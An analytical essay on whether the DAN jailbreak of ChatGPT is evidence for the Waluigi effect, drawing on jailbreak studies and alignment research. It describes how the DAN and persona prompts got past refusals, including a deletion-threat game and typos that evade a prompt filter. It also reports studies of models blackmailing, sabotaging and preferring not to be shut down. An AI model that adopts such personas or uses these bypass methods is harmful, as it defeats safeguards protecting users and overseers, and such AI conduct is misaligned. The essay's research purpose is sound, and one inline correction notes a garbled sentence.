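# The DAN jailbreak as evidence for Cleo Nardo's Waluigi effect hypothesis

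## What DAN was and what Nardo's essay says about it

The Waluigi effect is the hypothesis that training a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. It is named after Waluigi, the malicious counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The fullest statement of the idea is Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), published on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who work on AI safety.

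One of Nardo's examples was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that users gave ChatGPT to get it to write things OpenAI had trained it to refuse. Such prompts are called jailbreaks, and DAN was probably the most famous one in early 2023. People have cited it as evidence for the Waluigi effect ever since. Whether it is good evidence depends heavily on which of Nardo's claims it is meant to support.

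### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network processes a very large body of text, including parts of the internet, and learns to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about someone who, instead of turning left, turned some other way. From billions of sentences like this, the network learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The result is a base model, which has no set style of its own and continues whatever text it is given in the same style, whether that is the first page of a romance novel or half of a quarrel from a web forum.

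The second stage narrows this down. OpenAI (2022) started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to score replies as a human would, and adjusted the chatbot toward replies that scored well. It repeated this several times. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

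The people rating the replies followed written guidelines, including one against completing requests for illegal content. OpenAI relied on the model to generalise from the rated examples instead of trying to write an instruction for every possible request. So ChatGPT's "rules" were mostly tendencies in a network, backed up by a separate content filter, rather than a list that software checked before each reply. At the launch, OpenAI conceded that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and that slightly rewording a question could change the answer.

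### The DAN prompts

Users started looking for such rewordings immediately. The Washington Post, in *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), traced DAN to a December 2022 post on Reddit's ChatGPT forum by a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. He had seen other users get the chatbot to behave like a computer terminal, or to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that his own prompt took about an hour and a half of testing.

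In the prompt, Walker told ChatGPT to pretend to be a different AI named DAN, which he described mainly by what it lacked. DAN had escaped the usual limits on AI systems and did not have to follow anyone's rules for them. Walker told Getahun that the forum was full of people making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and that he meant his to be neutral. As he saw it, the wording asked only for replies that ignored the preset restrictions, not for bad content.

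The Washington Post reported that DAN blamed the CIA for the murder of President Kennedy, said it deeply wanted to become a real person, and gave the exact minute in 2045 when AI would become too smart for humans to control. It also explained how to remove a person's teeth as painfully as possible, and called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted". The chatbot itself added a reminder to stay in character at the end of the Hitler reply.

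Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT would refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, even while playing DAN. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes, but the company declined to comment. Redditors reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough, and the user SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game. ChatGPT began with 35 tokens, lost some each time it broke character, and would "cease to exist" at zero. Many users reported that the threat worked, although they had no way to carry it out.

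"DAN" refers to at least two kinds of prompt, one that asks ChatGPT to play a role and one that also threatens it with deletion. When someone attributes DAN's success to what RLHF did to ChatGPT, it is fair to ask which version they mean, since the threat in DAN 5.0 may account for part of its success.

### Janus and the naming of the effect

The link between DAN and the Waluigi effect is older than Nardo's essay. It goes back to February 2023 tweets by Janus, a pseudonymous AI alignment researcher, which are preserved in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme under the entry *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)*. On 8 February, Janus observed that DAN was an arbitrary prompt, yet people talked about it as if it were a shadow built into ChatGPT. Janus thought they had a point, because ChatGPT's restrictions and persona "naturally evoke an entity like DAN". Janus called this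 enantiodromia, the psychological term Carl Jung used for the tendency of an extreme to call up its opposite.

In the same tweet, Janus distinguished DAN from the base model. A base model can also "do anything", in the sense that it will continue any text. DAN is narrower, a story about doing anything in contempt of the restrictions that RLHF installed. If DAN were simply the base model's behavior returning, its success would show only that the training was shallow. Janus made the stronger claim that the restrictions themselves gave DAN its character. But Walker had put the restrictions into the prompt. A prompt that describes a character as having broken free of its rules will tend to produce one who talks about having broken free, so it is hard to tell from DAN alone how much of that talk came from the training and how much from Walker.

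Ten days later Janus made the point more generally, saying that when a character is confined to one-sided tendencies, an opposing shadow will often appear in the story, especially if the restrictions are in the prompt for the model to process. On 20 February a Twitter user called @kartographien named this the Waluigi effect and defined it to mean that after RLHF has trained a model to satisfy a property, it becomes easier to prompt the model into the exact opposite. The same user added that it was early days and nobody knew for sure. The next day Janus returned to the earlier example of DAN, describing it as "ChatGPT shadowed via the Waluigi Effect". Perhaps because of these tweets, people often credit Janus with the name and the essay. An online profile, *Janus*, lists both as misattributions.

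### Simulators, superposition and croissants

Nardo's essay appeared in the first days of March. It repeats @kartographien's Twitter definition almost word for word, except that it refers to training in general instead of training with RLHF.

The definition is based on simulator theory, a way of thinking about language models that Janus had worked out the year before. The text on the internet came from many kinds of sources, such as novelists, chess players, liars and people repeating things they half remember. A model that predicts this text well has to produce what each of them would have produced. Nardo therefore describes the model as a simulator of every process that has contributed text to the internet, and of processes that could have but never did, such as a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth II. The characters in the simulated text are called "simulacra", or personas.

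Usually the text so far fits many personas at once. Nardo says that the model's output is then a superposition of them, meaning a weighted mixture. Write *α*ₛ for the weight of persona *s*, and *P*ₛ for the probabilities that this persona gives to each possible next word. The model's own prediction is the weighted sum:

*P*(next word) = Σₛ *α*ₛ · *P*ₛ(next word)

Each new piece of text changes the weights roughly according to Bayes' rule. A persona's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of the new text under that persona. Suppose, for illustration, that a polite persona has a weight of 0.9 and a rebellious one 0.1, and the user types a line that is ten times as likely under the rebellious persona. Before normalization, the new weights are 0.9 and 1.0, so this one line raises the rebellious persona's share from 10% to about 53%.

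It is unclear how literally to take the mixture. Nardo uses it to describe the model's output and does not identify anything inside the network that corresponds to the mixture's weights. A reply in the essay's comments, about a forthcoming report on the theory's open problems, acknowledges that there is more than one way to divide the same model into personas. It says that without some principle for choosing the right division, the theory is "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". This seems like a large gap, because the theory is supposed to explain why one persona appears and not another.

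[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That is a large gap in a theory meant to explain why one persona appears and not another."]

The theory makes sense of some odd behaviour. Everything in a prompt is evidence about what sort of text the model is continuing, so an instruction may not have the effect its writer wanted. Nardo compares two characters, Alice and Jane. Describing Alice as smart, honest and helpful tends to improve the answers a model writes for her, because characters described that way more often give correct answers. Jane is described as perfectly honest and benevolent, with an IQ of 9000. Such descriptions mostly occur in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses blunder for the sake of the plot, so Jane's answers should be worse than Alice's. Adding a claim that the story is true does not help, because the claim is also part of the story.

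The croissant example applies the same reasoning to rules. Someone who wants a chatbot that dislikes croissants writes a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs. Bob agrees and makes some patriotic remarks about English breakfasts. Nardo suggests that a reader who found this at the start of a novel might think Bob really hates croissants, or might suspect that he loves them and is hiding it from a tyranny that polices breakfast. The model's Bob is a mixture of both. Nardo calls the sincere croissant-hater the "luigi" and the secret croissant-lover the "waluigi", and adds that the waluigi is more a criminal or rebellious version of the luigi than an evil one.

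Nardo gives three explanations for the effect: rules tend to appear where people break them, a character is easy to invert once someone has specified it, and stories pair heroes with villains. Nardo defines the effect in terms of training, but Bob, the character in the croissant example, is created by a prompt alone. Nardo treats prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF as different ways of applying the same pressure toward a character, but an example that involves only prompting cannot show that this is right.

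### What DAN does in the essay

Nardo's essay discusses DAN in a single paragraph, in a late section on jailbreaking. Nardo calls it probably the best-known jailbreak, says that the prompt produced a cool, rebellious persona hostile to OpenAI, and concludes that DAN was "the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT's RLHF training". The paragraph includes no transcript and no comparison with another model. It illustrates a theory that Nardo has already argued for on other grounds.

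Nardo then makes the broader claim that many jailbreaks are best described as deliberately collapsing the superposition into a waluigi. In Nardo's view, the badly behaved character is in the superposition from the start, and the user's job is to address the chatbot the way people in fiction address such characters, for instance by posing as a fellow rebel who has come to set it free. Nardo thinks the usual picture, in which a user tricks or coerces a well-behaved character into behaving badly, is mistaken and leads to weak jailbreaks.

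To test this, Nardo wrote a jailbreak around a rebel character called Chad McCool and tried it on the chatbot on 2 March 2023. Once the character was in place, it took hardly any effort to get the chatbot to produce racist pseudo-science, which most jailbreaks failed to extract. Nardo calls the technique's effectiveness "good evidence" for simulator theory as an explanation of the effect.

The result is some evidence for the hypothesis, because the theory suggested a kind of prompt and the prompt worked. But someone who holds the usual view would also expect an elaborate role-play to get past a chatbot's training some of the time, and Nardo doesn't report trying the same prompt on a model with less RLHF or none. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about how to write a jailbreak than about whether training made the jailbreak easier.

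DAN also doesn't support the essay's conjecture that conversations tend to fall into a waluigi and stay there. Nardo bases that conjecture on a theoretical argument and on the behaviour of "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### From illustration to stock example

Later writers gave DAN a bigger role. LessWrong's wiki entry *Waluigi Effect*, which Steven Byrnes edited and last updated in July 2023, lists most chatbot jailbreaks as real-world examples but names only DAN. Its definition is also looser than Nardo's. It requires only that a prompt can easily switch a model from one personality to the diametrically opposite one, and leaves out the idea that training made the switch easier. DAN meets this definition if one accepts that it was ChatGPT's opposite.

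Bove (2023) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Will A.I. go rogue like Waluigi from Mario Bros* that the effect had already happened several times, and mentioned a ChatGPT persona that was a Hitler apologist. Bove does not name DAN, though the description resembles the exchange in The Washington Post. The article treats the persona's bad reply as an instance of the effect without further argument.

People who cite DAN as evidence for the Waluigi effect may be defending any of three claims. The first is that training a model toward good behaviour makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. Testing this requires comparing models with more and less of that training. The second is that DAN was the assistant's opposite, not just the assistant without its refusals. Testing this requires examining how DAN behaved across many kinds of request. The third is that a model that falls into such a character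 stays there, and testing this requires following the conversation after the jailbreak has worked.

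## Does training toward good behaviour make the opposite easier to summon?

Nardo gives three reasons for the Waluigi effect and presents them as one explanation in three forms: rules often appear in text where they are broken, characters are easy to invert, and stories pair heroes with villains. All three seem roughly true, but they applied just as much to the base model before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. Showing that this training made the opposite behaviour easier to summon requires a further argument.

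### Rules and their violations

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo imagines a web forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants. Someone who reads the rule will expect users to discuss pink elephants later. Nardo thinks a language model learns this pattern and extends it to rules it has never seen.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested a related idea by training copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. Some copies were trained on the flawed code without comment, and others on the same code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Each model was then asked for ordinary things like database queries. Without this training, the model wrote flawed code 16.7% of the time. This rose to 83.3% after training on unlabelled flaws and 76.7% after training on labelled ones. Every output from the label-trained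 model also repeated the warning, as if the model had learned that flawed code follows a warning.

All of these rates are consistent with 30 outputs per condition. If that was the sample size, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the labels. Still, 76.7% is far above 16.7%, which supports Nardo's premise about rules, at least for a small model writing code.

It is weaker support for the Waluigi effect itself, because the training text contained the flawed code, whereas RLHF makes bad replies less likely. The condition closest to RLHF in Enkhbayar's experiment used extra secure code and didn't mention flaws, and the rate fell to 10.0%. That may differ from the untrained model by only two outputs, so it is hardly evidence against the effect, but the hypothesis predicts a rise.

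### Heroes and villains

Nardo's example of an inverted villain comes from *101 Dalmatians*. Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family, so a viewer can guess that someone like Cruella de Vil will appear. A language model trained on many stories can make the same prediction.

But Cruella is a separate character, and Roger doesn't turn into her. As one commenter on Nardo's essay pointed out, putting a villain into the chatbot's story could make the chatbot less likely to misbehave, because it would be playing the villain's opponent. Walker introduced DAN as a different AI, which fits the pattern better, but Walker had to write that character into the prompt.

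Another commenter objected that real conversations don't follow plots, and that models are trained on plenty of real conversations. Nardo agreed that the model's mixture of personas includes both real and fictional ones, but replied that a user can always write in the style of fiction to give the fictional ones more weight. This is a good argument that jailbreaks are possible, but it doesn't address whether training makes them easier.

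### The cost of reversing a character

The argument about information is the most precise of the three. Nardo describes a persona as a list of traits with a number attached to each, such as +0.8 for "polite" and −0.7 for "racist". Nardo argues that the traits are complex and the numbers are simple, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. On this account, training needs a lot of information to locate the assistant among all possible characters, but reaching the opposite character from there only requires changing some signs.

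In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that complexity depends on a coding scheme. For a language model, the natural scheme is tokens, the words and word fragments it reads. By Pope's count, opening a conversation with "Captain Picard" takes four tokens, two for the character and two to show that it is a conversation. "Evil Captain Picard" takes five, so the word that reverses the character makes up a fifth of the prompt, or a third of the description. Pope also gave a 17-token description that arguably uses more tokens for the signs than for the traits.

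Pope's counts show that the signs are not negligible, but one extra token still adds little, so a weaker form of Nardo's premise holds. The bigger problem is that "Evil Captain Picard" works on a model that nobody has trained to be a good Captain Picard, so the opposite can be easy to summon without that training.

Nardo suspects that the right measure is a persona's improbability under the model, rather than its Kolmogorov complexity. On that measure, the argument depends on how training changes the improbability of reversing the assistant persona. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant persona has an improbability of 20 bits in the base model and that reversing it adds 3 more. The waluigi then has an improbability of 23 bits, or a probability of about one in eight million. If training makes the assistant the default and reversal still adds only 3 bits, the waluigi's probability rises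 to about one in eight. But RLHF penalizes hostile replies. If it raises the improbability of reversal from 3 bits to 30, the waluigi becomes less likely than it was before training. The premise about traits and signs doesn't establish which of these happens.

### What "easier" could mean

Part of the disagreement is about the word "easier". It could mean that the opposite behaviour can now be described more briefly, that it is more probable than it was before training, or that it is more striking when it happens.

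Suppose a base model gives a hostile reply to some question 10% of the time, and training reduces this to 0.1%. Suppose also that a persona prompt raises the rate to 40% in both models. The prompt then multiplies the rate by 4 in the base model and by 400 in the trained model. Despite the larger relative increase, training has not made a hostile reply easier to get, because it is equally likely with the prompt and much less likely without it.

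This is close to Pope's main objection. Pope found Nardo's framing "incredibly bizarre" because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be nice, which made meanness harder to elicit, though not impossible. People then paid more attention to the occasional failures because they had become remarkable.

DAN fits this description well. Walker and other Reddit users had to work at the prompts, whereas a base model will continue an offensive text without such effort. If anything, the work that went into DAN suggests that OpenAI's training had made the behaviour harder to get. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because nobody ran the DAN prompts on a copy of the same model without the training, and a single jailbreak could work on a trained model whether training had helped, hurt or done nothing.

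Arthur Conmy, another researcher who commented on the essay, thought there was only weak evidence that training on a property makes its opposite easier to elicit. In Conmy's view, most of it came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which may just have had bad fine-tuning, while fine-tuning seemed to have made ChatGPT more robust. Conmy also pointed out that more capable models are better at following strange and subtle prompts of every kind, including jailbreaks. So if a newer chatbot is easier to push into an evil persona than an older one, the reason may be that it understands the request better. Conmy suggested that Nardo register predictions in advance and then test base and fine-tuned models blind. That seems like the right experiment, and it would have been much more informative than another jailbreak.

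### How RLHF could strengthen a waluigi

Nardo argues that a waluigi in hiding gives the same polite replies as the luigi, so raters score it just as highly and RLHF can't remove it. Nardo concludes that RLHF selects for both.

The commenter cfoster0 replied that this isn't enough. A persona that behaves like the luigi and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also have earned good scores, but nobody worries about it, presumably because it never affected what the model wrote during training. For RLHF to make the problem worse, some mechanism in the training has to strengthen deceptive personas relative to honest ones, and cfoster0 asked Nardo what it was.

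Nardo answered by imagining a thousand personas. In this picture, training removes those that behave badly, and the survivors notice and become deceptive. Other commenters objected that fine-tuning adjusts a single network a little at a time, and that the network doesn't contain a population of personas that could notice others being removed. Nardo had offered the argument tentatively, and it is hard to see how to turn it into a description of what the training algorithm does.

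A different commenter proposed a more concrete mechanism. Suppose that a circuit in the network produces good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive, and that the quantity is always positive during RLHF. Training strengthens the circuit without constraining what it does when the quantity is negative, where it might produce the reverse. The commenter had already found that a small agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far outside the training range. Somebody replied that incompetence is not the opposite of competence. The distinction matters because a chatbot that gives bad answers in unfamiliar situations is a well-known problem in machine learning, whereas a waluigi has to competently pursue the reverse of what it was trained to do.

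Nardo also cited experimental evidence from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) by Ethan Perez and colleagues. According to the summary Nardo quotes, language models expressed a preference for not being shut down, a willingness to coordinate with other AIs and several similar traits, most of which increased with model size and with the amount of RLHF.

Pope thought these results looked quite different from waluigis. The tests mostly asked a model for a one-word answer on whether it would make a given statement. With more RLHF, measured agreeableness and conscientiousness went up while Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism went down, roughly as one would expect from training a model to be helpful. The stated desire for self-replication also fell. Some of the increases Nardo pointed to, such as in the stated preference not to be shut down, are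 worrying for other reasons, but they don't make a chatbot the opposite of polite and helpful.

### A theorem about luigis and waluigis

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical version of the effect. Like Nardo, they treat a model as a combination of personas with weights that sum to one. But where Nardo adds the personas' predictions together, they multiply them, with each persona's weight as an exponent:

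*P*(outcome) ∝ Πₛ *P*ₛ(outcome)^*β*ₛ

They give each persona a vector that records how strongly it favours each outcome relative to its own average. The inner product of two vectors is positive when the personas favour similar outcomes and negative when they favour opposite ones. When the personas' weights change slightly, the model's log-probabilities shift by approximately the sum of the personas' vectors, each multiplied by the change in that persona's weight.

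Suppose training raises the luigi's weight while the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was. If the luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and its vector has length 1, that change alone would move the model by 0.10 in the luigi's direction. If the overall shift can have a length of at most 0.02, changes in the other personas' weights have to offset at least 0.08 of that movement.

One way to do this is to strengthen a waluigi. If its inner product with the luigi is −0.5, its weight has to rise by 0.16. The luigi's weight has risen by 0.10, so an unrelated persona has to lose 0.26 to keep the total weight the same. The other way is to weaken a persona that resembles the luigi. If its inner product with the luigi is 0.8, cutting its weight by 0.10 provides the whole 0.08 and offsets the luigi's gain without increasing the waluigi's weight.

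So the theorem doesn't establish that a luigi always brings a waluigi with it, although Lee and colleagues say so in the abstract. They do state a special case in which there is only one waluigi, no other persona loses weight, and the waluigi has to grow. But the weights must sum to one, so if the luigi gains weight and no other persona loses any, the waluigi has to shrink. No sufficiently small update can therefore meet all of these conditions. Allowing unrelated personas to lose weight, as in the example with 0.26, fixes this.

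The more important assumption is that behaviour barely changes. It has some basis, since developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point during fine-tuning. But the purpose of training an assistant is to change how the model behaves. If the permitted shift in the example were 0.10 instead of 0.02, there would be nothing to offset. When the shift is small, a growing waluigi mostly cancels the growing luigi, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more hostile replies from the model as it stands. The theorem doesn't address whether a prompt could then bring the waluigi out more easily.

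Lee and colleagues describe their result as a theoretical baseline. They write that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for components of a probability model, and that these components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network. They also prove that any model's predictions can be split into components in many different ways. The result is best read as showing that a waluigi could grow under certain conditions, and it leaves open whether those conditions held for ChatGPT.

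### Experiments on training

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), reports the experiment that comes closest to showing the effect. They fine-tuned a model only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

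This supports the idea that training toward a good character can make a bad one easy to elicit. But the bad character came from the films, which the model had already learned about in pre-training. Someone could presumably have got similar behaviour from the original model by asking it to play the Terminator of 1984. The fine-tuning made the year alone enough to trigger it. It is unclear how far this extends to an assistant like ChatGPT, which had no famous evil predecessor that a date could evoke.

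Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested the effect of training text much more broadly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, a good one and one that would help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or escape control. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%. On a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the text about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the text about misbehaving AIs made no difference.

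The documents about well-behaved AIs often described an AI that considers the bad action and then decides against it, and the model trained on them learned to make good decisions. This text should have been risky if putting a rule next to the temptation to break it were enough to summon a waluigi. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the warning was followed by flawed code, and the model learned to write flawed code. Both results make sense if a model mostly learns what tends to come next, and neither requires it to invert anything.

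The benefit also survived further training. Tice and colleagues put all of their models through the same fine-tuning for chat and safety, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the good text did so 9% of the time. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary model after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend, on theoretical grounds, deliberately bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it.

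The models were small and answered questions with two options, and the researchers measured their default choices, not their responses to a determined jailbreaker. The results count strongly against the idea that training toward good behaviour makes bad behaviour more common, but less strongly against the idea that it makes bad behaviour easier to elicit.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar findings for a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They placed it in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In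 a separate experiment that started from a base model, training on stories about good AIs and documents about Claude's intended character reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Some of the training generalized badly. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of held-out checks. This isn't a Waluigi effect, which would require behaviour elsewhere to have become worse.

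Kutasov and colleagues think the remaining bad behaviour comes mostly from gaps in the safety training. In a situation that the training didn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests another explanation for DAN, since Walker's prompt also gave the AI a new name. On this account, the prompt moved ChatGPT away from the character OpenAI had trained and towards a stock rebellious AI that the model had already learned in pre-training.

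## Was DAN the assistant's opposite?

Nardo's description of DAN as "the perfect waluigi" implied two independent claims. The first is that DAN's traits were the opposite of the assistant's, and the second is that DAN was easy to elicit because OpenAI had already built the assistant.

### DAN's traits

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives an example profile of ChatGPT as polite, somewhat liberal, fairly smart, not racist and not very deceitful. Reversing every trait produces someone rude, conservative, stupid, racist and deceitful. This character would make a poor jailbreak, since people who ask forbidden questions usually want correct answers. A useful waluigi has to keep some of the assistant's traits, and Nardo gives no rule for which ones. Nardo does remark that a waluigi is more a rebel than a villain, which suggests that rule-following is the trait that must be reversed. But then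 any character willing to break the rules would qualify, and calling DAN the assistant's opposite would add little to the observation that it didn't refuse.

The most systematic evidence on DAN comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and studied the 11 largest groups. The group they call "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants.

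The most typical prompt in this group frees DAN from OpenAI's rules and tells it to make up information it doesn't have. The prompt also lists giving helpful answers to the user's questions as one of DAN's goals. So it reverses the assistant's obedience to OpenAI and some of its honesty, but keeps its helpfulness.

DAN seems to have kept the assistant's manners too. Shen and colleagues scored ChatGPT's replies with Google's Perspective tool, which rates how toxic a text is. Only 0.01% of the replies to Basic prompts, about one of 9,750, counted as toxic. This is a reasonable test of politeness but not of whether DAN's answers were harmful, because the tool would probably give a low score to calm instructions for committing fraud.

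The "Opposite" group is much closer to what Nardo describes. Its prompts tell the model to play two characters, one who gives a normal reply and one who always contradicts it. The model therefore writes the assistant's answer first and has something specific to reverse. Over 13% of the replies to these prompts were toxic, compared with over 22% for the "Toxic" group, whose prompts require profanity in every sentence. Shen and colleagues attribute the high rates to instructions to swear or attack ChatGPT's normal replies. If reversing the assistant's obedience tended to reverse its other traits, DAN should have been rude without being told to be.

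It is less clear whether asking for an opposite was a better way to get forbidden answers. The researchers single out two groups of prompts as especially effective, Toxic and "Advanced", the second of which combines several tricks. They don't say this about Opposite, but its prompts didn't necessarily do worse than ordinary DAN prompts.

### How well the prompts worked

To measure success, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each of 55 jailbreak prompts, five from every group. A reply counted as a success only if it actually answered the question. They repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT:

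| Version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because ChatGPT usually answered questions in some areas, such as political lobbying and legal opinions. For questions about illegal activity, the average jailbreak raised the March model's rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

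The drop in November is weak evidence that OpenAI had made the DAN persona harder to elicit. When the researchers attached jailbreaks that no longer worked to the question of what 1 + 1 is, the model refused to answer that too. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized the prompts themselves. Introducing typos into 10% of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the persona may have been about as available as before to anyone who could get past the safeguard.

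The same study offers a rough test of whether DAN depended on the assistant being trained first. Dolly, an open model from Databricks, was not trained with RLHF. It answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak and 87.0% with one. A jailbreak makes little difference to a model that rarely refuses, so in that sense jailbreaks do need a trained assistant, but every explanation of jailbreaks implies this. Dolly was also much smaller than ChatGPT and had different training data, and the researchers recorded whether it answered, not whether it took on a rebellious character.

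### Explanations that don't need an opposite

One alternative is that OpenAI's training gave ChatGPT two competing objectives, following users' instructions and refusing harmful requests. A DAN prompt brings these into conflict, and the model often follows the instructions. This idea is usually credited to *Jailbroken* (2023) by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. Ackles and Whitson still explain DAN this way in *Blind Compliance* (2026).

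If they are right, DAN should keep the assistant's helpfulness and change mainly where the prompt asks for a change, which is roughly what Shen and colleagues found. Prompts with no persona should also work if they include an instruction that conflicts strongly enough with refusing. Like Nardo's account, this one attributes DAN to OpenAI's training, but it points to the training to do what users ask and doesn't require an inverted character.

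Ackles and Whitson also credit DAN with a success rate of at least 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They seem to have misread Shen and colleagues, who found that five of their 55 prompts exceeded 95% on both models.

*Blind Compliance* mainly examines a newer persona prompt that is popular among people who jailbreak Anthropic's Claude. Its character is in love with the user and complies out of devotion. The character is hard to describe as the assistant's opposite, because it exaggerates the assistant's eagerness to please. The prompt's creator has posted examples of Claude Opus 4.6 producing malware and other prohibited content in this role. The creator also says that prompts like DAN didn't work well on Claude, and has built the version for Claude Opus 5.5 around forged policies. These are a jailbreaker's advertisements rather than measured success rates, so they are only weak evidence of how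 well personas work on current models.

DAN could also have been a stock villain, the rebellious AI, that the model had already learned in pre-training. If so, the character should exist in the base model, before anyone has trained an assistant for it to oppose. It should also have stock traits that the prompt didn't request. DAN's stated wish to become a real person, which The Washington Post reported, looks like one of these, though a single anecdote is weak evidence.

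A commenter on Nardo's essay proposed a third alternative, based on genre. In this view, RLHF in effect teaches the model a new genre, conversations between a user and a language model that turns down improper requests. A jailbreak full of fictional tropes makes the model more likely to continue the text as fiction, where that convention doesn't apply. The commenter accepted that the model maintains a mixture of characters, but thought that genre might matter more. The commenter also thought that the assistant genre doesn't include assistants who turn out to be secretly evil.

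If genre is what matters, a convincing story should work even when its hero is not the assistant's opposite. Nardo's own advice on jailbreaking fits this idea. Another commenter used Nardo's Chad McCool prompt and got instructions for hot-wiring a car, but the chatbot refused a second request added to the same story. Nardo replied that making a character prove his loyalty twice on the same page was unnatural, so the text no longer resembled conventional fiction. This explanation relies on genre and doesn't mention reversed traits. Shen and colleagues likewise found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and role-play.

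All of these accounts predict that DAN prompts will sometimes work, so success rates do little to distinguish between them. Evidence about what happens inside a model is more useful.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The most relevant evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

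In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same thing with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at a time. They identified the features that became more active after the bad training, then turned each one up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed the bad behaviour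 in the misaligned models.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the toxic persona feature responded to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. They used another model, o3-mini, to pick out prompts that described a transgressive persona in detail. They then calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the feature more than a randomly chosen prompt of another kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The feature scored 0.96 against benign prompts and 0.93 against jailbreaks without a persona.

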